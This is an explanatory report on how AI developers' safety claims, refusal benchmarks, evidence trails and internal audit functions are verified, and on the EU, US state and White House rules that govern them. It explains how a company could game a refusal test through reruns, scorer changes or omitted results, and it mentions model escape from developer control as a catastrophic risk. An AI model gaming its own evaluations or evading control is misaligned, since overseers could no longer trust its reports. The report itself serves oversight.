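# Internal audit of AI governance: how safety metrics, attestations and evidence trails are verified

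## What is checked when an AI developer's safety claims are audited?

Companies that build large AI models publish statements about how they keep those models safe. Many have a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The company then reports, usually in a document released alongside the model, that it ran the tests and that the model did not reach the threshold. Outsiders have almost no way to check this because the company holds the test prompts, the raw results and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. In an audit, someone with access to these records compares them with the company's statement.

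The vocabulary comes from accounting and product certification, and people in AI use it loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, defines three of the terms. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that what it states is accurate or that it meets a standard. For example, a company that sends harmful requests to a model and counts the refusals is doing evaluation. Checking that it ran this test in March, on the model it names, is verification, and an audit can include both.

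### Three questions about one claim

A hypothetical developer declares that it gives every release candidate (a model version it is considering releasing) a refusal test of 1,000 prompts, each asking for help with something harmful. It says it releases a candidate only if the model refuses at least 95% of the prompts and two named officers sign. The refusal rate is a declared metric, meaning a safety measurement with a stated method and, in this case, a threshold. The two signatures are a control, which is a step that should prevent or detect a failure.

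A sceptic of this declaration can ask whether the developer ran the test, whether it reported the result truthfully, and whether the number of refusals, 950 out of 1,000 prompts, measures what people wanted to know about the model.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies publish for testing and certification, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means confirming that a claim is true, typically a claim about past events or results already obtained. Validation means confirming that something is plausible for a specific intended use. Verification therefore covers whether the test took place and whether the report is honest, while validation covers whether the test is any good. A test can fail validation even when everything else is in order. If 50 of the 1,000 prompts concern chemical weapons, a candidate that answers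 40 of those and refuses everything else still scores 96% and passes.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined four datasets from HELM Safety, a public safety leaderboard, that might plausibly measure a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, with mean pass rates between 92% and 94%, so the scores barely distinguished the models. On the fourth, HarmBench, a single tendency to refuse could not explain which of 81 models passed which of 398 items. A statistical model with separate factors for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted unseen results better than the best single-factor model (a prediction error of 0.258 against 0.322). A single refusal score on HarmBench therefore combines several behaviours, and two models with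 the same score may differ on the one a reader cares about.

Researchers call this missing quality construct validity, which means that a test represents what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks with 29 expert reviewers and found recurring weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined, tested and scored their targets. Repeating a test does not fix these weaknesses, because a benchmark can reproduce the same score while under-covering its target, as noted in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. If an auditor re-runs the invented developer's test and gets 96% again, this is good evidence that the first result was real but adds no evidence about chemical weapons.

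A governance audit examines approvals, decision rights and records, mainly to establish whether a safety test took place and whether the developer reported it truthfully. The auditor can check both by comparing the developer's statements with the records the test left behind. It is harder to check whether the test is a good one. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that in many cases no objective label exists for whether a response is "unsafe", so the auditor has no record to check the test's labels against.

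Still, an auditor cannot accept a meaningless measure. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance work outside historical accounts, requires suitable criteria. Its guidance notes that different criteria give different measurements of the same thing. For example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved, another by repeat purchases. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to set the metrics themselves. The audit would then cover whether the test is worth using, but auditors would also need to be good at AI measurement.

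### Who checks, and how sure they are

ISO/IEC classify checkers by their relation to the thing under review. First-party checking is done by the organisation that provides the thing, or that is itself under review. An internal audit by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts for the company and under its control. Second-party checking is done by someone with a user's interest in the thing, such as a hospital that wants to buy the model. Regulators who protect consumers also count as second parties. Third-party checking is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

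The developer's own internal audit team, which reports to the board, may see nearly everything, but it works for the company it is judging. Third parties have less of this conflict of interest, but Brundage and colleagues observe that they often lack enough access to assess the risks, and propose giving third-party auditors deep and secure access to non-public information.

The weight a signed statement deserves also depends on the checker's relationship to the developer. An attestation is a signed statement that something is true or that someone did something. A self-attestation is one that a developer signs about its own conduct without an outside check. ISO/IEC use "declaration" for a first party's attestation and "certification" for a third party's. The invented developer's promise about its refusal test is so far only a declaration.

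An auditor provides assurance, an evidence-backed conclusion about a claim, at one of two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, such as that the developer tested its release candidates as declared, in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, perhaps examining fewer releases and relying more on conversations with staff. The auditor then gives a negative conclusion, that nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim is materially wrong, which a hurried reader can easily mistake for reasonable assurance.

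Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, according to the IAASB, partly because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive". Auditors ordinarily cannot quantify the level of assurance they reach. Limited assurance varies especially widely, from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable, so the auditor's report must summarise the procedures behind it. Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four assurance levels for frontier AI.

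### Controls on paper and in practice

Auditors check both whether a control is designed effectively and whether it operates effectively, a distinction that is old and well developed in financial auditing. Under *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditing the controls behind a company's accounts, a control is designed effectively if it would prevent or detect the errors it is meant to address when competent people with the proper authority operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it is working as designed and the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence.

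In the refusal-test example, the design question is whether requiring two signatures could stop a bad release. It might not if both officers report to the executive who set the launch date. The operating question is whether both officers signed before every release. A procedure can pass one of these tests and fail the other, for example when it is well designed but everyone skips it.

The PCAOB ranks audit methods from weakest to strongest as inquiry (asking the officers), observation, inspection of documents and re-performance of the control. It rules that inquiry alone cannot support a conclusion that a control is effective. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax to show what a review of documents can miss. Equifax had documented risk registers and policies for handling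 incidents, but attackers exploited known vulnerabilities that it had not patched.

The PCAOB accepts that a control may be effective despite occasional deviations, since no control gives absolute assurance. This principle fits AI safety badly. The invented developer said it tested *every* release candidate. If it tested 39 out of 40, an accountant might reasonably call the control effective, but the public claim would still be false, and the untested candidate could be the dangerous one. An auditor of safety claims has to decide at the outset whether to audit the control or the company's published claim about it.

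### Fingerprints and signatures

To check a claim after the event, a reviewer needs an evidence trail, meaning linked records that trace the claim back to the run, model, data and people behind it. Two cryptographic tools help keep these records linked.

A hash is a short value that an algorithm computes from a file of any size. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash, and NIST, the US standards institute, calls its approved algorithms secure because nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same hash. If the developer records the model's hash on the day of the test, a reviewer with access can later compute the hash of the released model and check whether the two match.

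A digital signature is a code that the signer makes from a file with a secret key. Others can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature indicates whose key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can also use it as evidence to convince a third party that the signer signed the file.

Neither tool verifies that the contents are true. If an officer signs a file containing a false score, the signature will still be valid.

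### The refusal test, link by link

Seven steps connect the hypothetical developer's promise to its published result: defining the test, choosing the model version, running the test, scoring the results, making the decision, signing off and publishing. Any of these steps can fail without changing the public statement, "The model passed our refusal test with 96%."

The definition is the easiest to tamper with quietly. The developer has promised 1,000 prompts without saying which ones, and it has a good reason to keep them private, since published prompts can end up in training data. If a team swaps the hundred hardest prompts for easier ones between releases, the developer still has a 1,000-prompt refusal test, but outsiders comparing this year's 96% with last year's don't know that the two results come from different sets of prompts.

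The tested model may also differ from the released one. For example, a team might test a model, train it a little further to fix an unrelated complaint, and then release the new version. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors confirm cryptographically that the evaluated and deployed versions match, and comparing hashes of the model files would detect this change. It would miss what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift, where the model file stays identical but settings that affect the product's behavior change, such as the standing instructions or the threshold of a filter that blocks harmful requests.

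A team can repeat a test until the model passes. Suppose a candidate model has a 94% chance of refusing each prompt, just under the pass mark, and its answers vary independently from one run to the next. Its chance of reaching 950 refusals is about one in ten in a single run, but the chance that at least one of five runs passes is about 41%. A team that keeps the passing run and deletes the other four can accurately say that it ran the test and got the score. Reporting habits in the field make this easier to get away with. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that only 16% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

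A person, or more often another AI model, then has to decide which answers count as refusals. To measure how much this step affects the results, Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected responses from 13 open models once and scored the same responses using the methods of five safety benchmarks. On one set of prompts, a scorer that flagged almost anything that looked like an answer marked about 97% of responses unsafe. Another marked 45% unsafe, and the one with the strictest definition of harm, which required specific harmful details, marked 12%. A developer that switches from the first kind of scorer to the last can make a failing model look much better without changing the model, and nobody outside will know unless the developer publishes the scoring rule.

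If a candidate scores 94.1%, below the threshold, as a deadline approaches, the release meeting can exempt it from the rule for release candidates by reclassifying it as a "preview", without falsifying anything. To detect the reclassification, an auditor would need a complete list of releases, and would have to read the minutes and compare actual releases with the stated threshold. Gomez and colleagues include this comparison in their list of example checks.

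Genuine signatures can still be worthless as a control. Suppose one officer reads the results and signs before release, while the other is travelling, signs two days after the model goes live, and backdates the signature. Unless an independent record shows when each officer signed, an auditor can't distinguish this file from one where both officers did their job.

Publication comes last, and the simplest failure at this stage is omission. The developer may publish the 96% but leave out the four failed runs, the change of scorer, or the preview that went out at 94.1%. Even if every sentence in the document is accurate, the IAASB counts omissions as misstatements, intentional or not, so an auditor working to its standard has to look for results the developer did not publish.

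## What must developers measure, record and have audited?

An auditor needs fixed criteria to compare the records with. A financial auditor uses accounting standards that the company did not write. An auditor of AI safety claims in December 2026 mostly has to use the developer's own safety framework, because the US state laws on the subject require large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

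Some of the criteria are legally binding and others are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in Europe, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. California's law on frontier models, the ones trained with the most computing power, has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, has no legal force.

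### What safety frameworks commit companies to

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical framework sets out the dangerous capabilities and their thresholds, when the company will test its models, and which security measures and safeguards it will add if a model crosses a threshold.

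Two early frameworks said how often to test, but only one made the interval a requirement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its October 2024 version, called for a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, counted in calendar time. An auditor can check this by comparing two dates, and a nine-month gap is a breach. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its first version of May 2024, gave a shorter interval of three months of fine-tuning progress, but said only that the company was "aiming to" test that often. A nine-month gap would miss that aim, but an auditor could not report it as a breach. Both companies have since rewritten these documents, so an auditor also has to establish which version applied at the time of a given release.

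Under the IAASB's assurance standard, criteria are reliable if different practitioners using them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. A promise of "appropriate" evaluations and "sufficient" safeguards does poorly on this test, because two careful auditors could read the same file and disagree, and the company could defend almost anything it had done. The hypothetical developer's rule of 1,000 prompts, a 95% pass mark and every release candidate is much more reliable, because a single missing result would breach it.

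Exceptions can also weaken a precise commitment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. An auditor can easily check for the public acknowledgement. The other two conditions depend on the company's judgement. The auditor can ask for the written analysis and check whether it predates the decision, but has little basis for saying that the company judged wrongly.

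A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives the company a reason to write a vaguer one. A developer that promises a 95% refusal rate risks a fine if the measured rate is 94.1%, while one that promises "robust testing" risks much less. The state laws list the topics a framework must cover but let the developer set the thresholds, so they do little to discourage vague commitments.

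### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did, must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

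The Code requires more precision than the American laws do. A signatory's framework must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory gives the framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It also gives the Office a Model Report on each model, normally by the time of release, with the evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

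Five random samples are almost no check on a reported score. Suppose the invented developer reports its 96% refusal rate with five such samples. Forty of the 1,000 answers are failures, so the chance that the samples include even one is only about 18%. The samples do show what the prompts looked like and make it harder to fabricate a test. To check the score, the AI Office would need to ask for more samples, which it can do.

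Commitment 8 deals with who is responsible inside the company, and it separates four jobs:

- Oversight of the company's risk processes goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks goes to the executives whose work creates them, for example the head of research.
- Support and monitoring goes to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
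- Assurance goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or independent body whether the processes are adequate.

Under the Code, a signatory that allocates the jobs this way is presumed to have met the measure. An auditor can check much of this from documents, using the organisation chart to see whether the chief risk officer also runs a product team and board minutes to see whether the head of internal audit ever reported. The person responsible for assurance should be supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent", but by external assurance only "as appropriate". A signatory that never hires an outside auditor can therefore argue that it has kept Commitment 8.

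The record-keeping duties are the most important part of the chapter for an auditor. Signatories must keep a detailed description of the model's architecture, the evaluations and their results, and the safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing one method over another. The records can be kept in different systems as long as the company can retrieve them. A reviewer in 2030 could in principle use them to find out why a developer accepted a result at a release meeting in 2026. However, the developer writes the description of an evaluation afterwards and may leave out failed runs.

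The Code does require signatories to supplement their own tests of the model for systemic risks with tests by adequately qualified independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. One covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The other applies if the signatory looked early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the absence of outside evaluators in the Model Report. External evaluators measure what the model can do, but they have no duty to check whether the company ran its own tests as declared or whether the right committee saw the results.

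The duties have applied since August 2025. The AI Office said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

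Developers can also be fined for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request, or for refusing it access to a model. The Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These verification powers are strong, but the Commission has to decide to use them, and the Act requires no regular audit.

### California and New York

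California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it approaches thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and internal governance. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

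Under SB 53, the developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also send the Office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months by default. If it redacts a published document, it must keep the redacted information for five years. The Act has no general requirement to keep raw test results, so a developer may be able to delete its logs after writing the summary without violating the Act.

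SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation for false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework. But the law doesn't assign anyone to look for violations, so the Attorney General has to learn of them from a journalist, a rival or an employee. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The later section on the record of self-attestation covers the breaches that critics have alleged.

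In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. It also required them to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The amended Act instead follows California's approach of published frameworks and summaries. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes California, New York and Illinois as using the same core template.

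From 1 January 2027, large developers in New York must publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The state has already opened registration for them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the RAISE Act, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York, like California, does not require an independent audit.

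### The Illinois audit

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, repeats most of these requirements and adds a yearly audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the change as a shift from relying on disclosure to requiring independent verification.

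The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version printed before final passage, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with one section of the Act. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. That section includes the duty to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so the auditor has to check whether the company followed its framework, which becomes the main criterion of the audit.

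The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. On a plain reading, the audit must therefore cover whether the developer's public claims are true. Suppose the refusal test concerns chemical weapons, and the developer published the 96% but left out four failed runs. The auditor would have to consider whether the omission made the statement misleading, and whether the developer could reasonably have believed it didn't.

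The audit's stated scope excludes incident reporting, which is covered in a different section. The auditor will look at how the framework deals with incidents, but has no express duty to check whether the company reported each one within Illinois's 72-hour deadline. The scope is also limited to catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways: expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of its developer or user. A developer's claims about bias or about how its chatbot treats teenagers fall outside the audit unless the framework covers them.

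The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The audit clause does not expressly bar a firm from auditing controls it helped design, but the report must disclose conflicts of interest among the staff involved and how the firm manages them.

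Under the Act, the developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These restrictions have a good security reason, because the files could describe how to get dangerous help from a model. But an auditor who leaves without notes will struggle to defend a finding later, and auditing standards normally expect auditors to document the evidence behind their conclusions. The Act also doesn't require developers to keep full logs of their tests, so an auditor might find only summaries.

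The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real power. It must also describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The wording leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement. The developer that tested 39 of its 40 release candidates might well have substantially complied, and the untested one would appear in the report only if the auditor considered the gap material. The text also doesn't specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance.

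Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The developer chooses the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those grounds permit. The Illinois General Assembly's text allows these redactions even when officials ask to see the report, so the people enforcing the law may see less than the auditor did.

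Developers must provide the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Outside researchers could then automatically compare a company's statements from one model to the next and notice when a test is no longer reported.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The White House accord calls for an outside check sooner than Illinois does. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the problems it finds get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also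 assess whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from the other three layers.

As written, this resembles the arrangement that banks and other regulated companies use, and it covers more of the organisation than California's law does. But it creates no regulatory requirement. President Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" would also allow a company to hire a firm that tests the model but never checks whether the release controls operated.

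The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed deadlines with the administration, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

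Oddly, the auditor arrives up to a month before the standards it is supposed to audit against. With no standards to apply, it might help to write them, and would then be judging its own advice. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about a firm that reviews controls it helped to design, and points out that the accord does not define who may do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the gap is plain from the accord's terms. Some of the signatories already host outside assessors, whose findings a later section covers.

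Congress may eventually replace some of this with federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none enacted as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

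### Where regulators rely on the developer's word

In the table, "own word" means the developer makes the statement and no outsider routinely checks it, although a regulator may investigate. The accord is not in the table because it is not law.

| Duty | EU AI Act and Code (signatories) | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a safety framework | AI Office receives a copy | Public can read it | Public can read it |
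| Follow the framework | Own word; AI Office can demand documents | Own word | Independent auditor checks yearly from 2028 |
| Report the company's own test results truthfully | Own word, with at least five samples per relevant evaluation | Own word | Own word at release; auditor may examine it later |
| Have outsiders test the model | Required, with two exceptions that the developer must justify | Developer says how far outsiders took part | Developer says how far outsiders took part |
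| Keep records of tests | Description and results for ten years | No general duty to keep raw results | No general duty to keep raw results in the audit provisions |
| Report serious incidents | Own word | Own word, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Own word, within 72 hours; outside the audit's stated scope |
| Have internal controls assessed | Internal assurance; external "as appropriate" | No audit required | Independent auditor assesses them yearly from 2028 |

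## How does an internal audit function work inside an AI company?

The EU Code suggests someone such as a head of internal audit for its assurance role. An internal audit function is a specific team with its own reporting line, which gives it most of its value. Banks and most listed companies have had one for years, but AI developers have only recently started to build them.

### The Three Lines Model

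The Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, divides a company's work on risk into three roles. The first line makes and sells the product and is responsible for the risks that come with it. In an AI company, these are the people who train models and turn them into products. The second line is made up of specialists, such as security or compliance staff, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. Internal audit, the third line, examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

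In the refusal-test example, the engineer who runs the 1,000 prompts is in the first line. The safety lead, who reviews the score and can object to the release, is in the second. The auditor, in the third line, asks months later whether the safety lead saw all five runs or only the one that passed.

A safety team with the power to object resembles internal audit but is less independent. The IIA holds that second-line staff such as these are never fully independent of management, even when they have a direct line to the board, because their advice is part of how management decides. Internal auditors take no part in those decisions, and they decline to give assurance on any activity that they run or recently ran.

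Internal audit reports to the board because outside directors work part-time and learn about the company mostly from its executives, who may tell them what they seem to want to hear. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) treats this as a principal-agent problem, in which the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk but knows less about it than the executives it oversees. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report and might warn, for example, that its method is flawed. If the head of audit worked for the chief risk officer, they would have to criticise their boss's work to their boss's superiors.

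Under the IIA model, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the team's plan and resources, and meets the head without management present. The head may still report to a senior executive for administrative purposes. The IIA replaced its paper on the model in July 2026, but *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the core structure as unchanged. According to a summary in the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a head of audit who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards to protect the team's independence. The roles could easily overlap in this way at a young AI company, where the first person who understands risk management may have to both build the processes and audit them.

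The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require professional scepticism, which means looking for evidence behind management's statements instead of trusting them. The standards also call for auditors to have unrestricted access to the records they need, and AI companies have the most trouble meeting this requirement.

### From auditing an algorithm to auditing a company

In AI research, the idea of an internal audit goes back to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which set out a procedure called SMACTR, short for scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors work out what a system is for and whom it could harm, map the people and processes behind it, and collect the documents its developers produced. Then they test the system and compare the results with the company's ethical principles, ideally before launch, when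 the company can still change or abandon the product.

Schuett points out that this literature uses "internal audit" loosely to mean any audit by insiders. A SMACTR audit examines one system, whereas a third-line team examines how the whole company manages risk, year after year. The systems have also changed since Raji and colleagues used the example of a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The booth has a single purpose and a short list of ways to go wrong, and nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model. Auditors also have firmer criteria now, because they can work from safety frameworks as well as a company's ethical principles.

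Schuett argues that a third-line team at an AI developer would have three benefits, the main one being that it could find risk practices that don't work. The people who evaluate a model during training often built it and want to release it, so they may skip a test or play down a worrying result without quite noticing. Safety frameworks have the same weakness at a larger scale. Several commit the company to pause if its safeguards are inadequate, but a pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. An auditor could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company was following its framework or only completing the required paperwork.

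The second benefit is a better-informed board. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information from them, and most of those directors soon left the board. Because many details were not public, Schuett doesn't claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome. The third benefit is that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous, but whose manager wants to release it, could tell someone independent of that manager without taking secrets outside the company.

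Schuett's paper identifies serious limits to internal audit. Audits cause friction and delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods and caused the assessment to be repeated, adding weeks or months. He thinks the delay would have been in society's interest and perhaps in OpenAI's. Senior managers may also capture the audit team through informal influence, whatever the formal reporting lines. The quality of the audit team also depends on its members, and few people know both AI and auditing.

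The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Studies cited by Schuett associate it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These associations may not be causal, since well-run companies may be more willing to pay for good auditors. When Schuett wrote, no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function to study.

### Five stages, from risks to findings

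Schuett left open how a developer would set up the function and what it would do day to day. Gomez and colleagues address this by adapting the IIA's guidance into five stages. Their sample documents are invented but give a good idea of the paperwork.

The auditors begin by learning what the company is trying to do and what it has promised. They read strategy papers, board materials, regulatory filings and the safety framework.

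Next they identify the risks and rank them, usually by likelihood and impact, in a risk register. The sample has five entries:

| Risk | Score | Trend | Last assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use the model's hacking abilities for a catastrophic cyberattack | 15 | Rising | Q4 2025 |
| A state steals the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) | 15 | Steady | Q3 2025 |
| Insiders misuse an unreleased model | 8 | Steady | No date |
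| A test for dangerous capabilities misses one that matters | 10 | Rising | No date |
| The model helps someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 15 | Rising | No date |

In the third stage, the team lists everything it could audit, which auditors call the audit universe. For the cyberattack risk, Gomez and colleagues trace the ways an attack could happen, break one of them into steps, and mark the points where a control should stop it. Their list has five items: tests for cyber capabilities, filters that block harmful output, monitoring of the model after release, incident response, and the release decision.

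A team can't audit everything at once, so in the fourth stage it writes a plan, usually for twelve months, which the board or one of its committees approves. Effort should go where the most risk remains after the existing controls have done their work. The sample plan contains three audits:

| Quarter | Subject | Auditor days | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Tests for dangerous cyber capabilities | 100 | Test data and results, the method, completed evaluations, interviews with evaluators |
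| Q2 | Filters that block harmful output | 100 | Filter design and training data, results of adversarial tests, records of users evading the filters |
| Q3 | Response to incidents | 80 | Policy and playbooks, incident logs, results of practice exercises, ability to withdraw a model |

These three audits would take 280 days, more than one person's working year, and they all concern a single risk. The weapons risk does not appear in the plan, although it has the joint highest score in the register, a rising trend and no date of last assessment. The plan is only an extract, so the omission may mean nothing. Still, a director who received these two pages from a real company should ask about the omission, which the plan alone would not reveal.

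In the fifth stage, fieldwork and reporting, the auditors identify the controls that the company relies on, check their design and operation, and send their findings to management and the board. The sample finding, rated medium, is that the company's incident logs do not keep enough of the conversation for investigators to work out what happened, because a routine deletion rule removed key data before the investigation began. This makes repeat incidents more likely. The auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, such as 90 days. Management replies with an action, an owner in information security and a due date, "subject to legal review".

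The company in this example investigated the incident, as it had presumably promised to do, but it had already destroyed the evidence under its own rules. Nobody lied or skipped a step, and an outsider reading the incident policy would never find the problem. The last four words of management's reply also give the auditors a reason to return after the due date and ask for proof that the change was made.

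### Models, systems and governance

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. A model-level audit examines the model's behaviour and the tests and filters around it. The auditors might check whether the invented developer's refusal test catches what it should, or whether the refusal rate has changed since release. This takes rare technical skill, and the findings go out of date quickly because both the model and the attacks on it keep changing. It also leaves out the rest of the company, so auditors could find that a model refuses 96% of harmful requests but miss that nobody monitors what happens with the other 4%.

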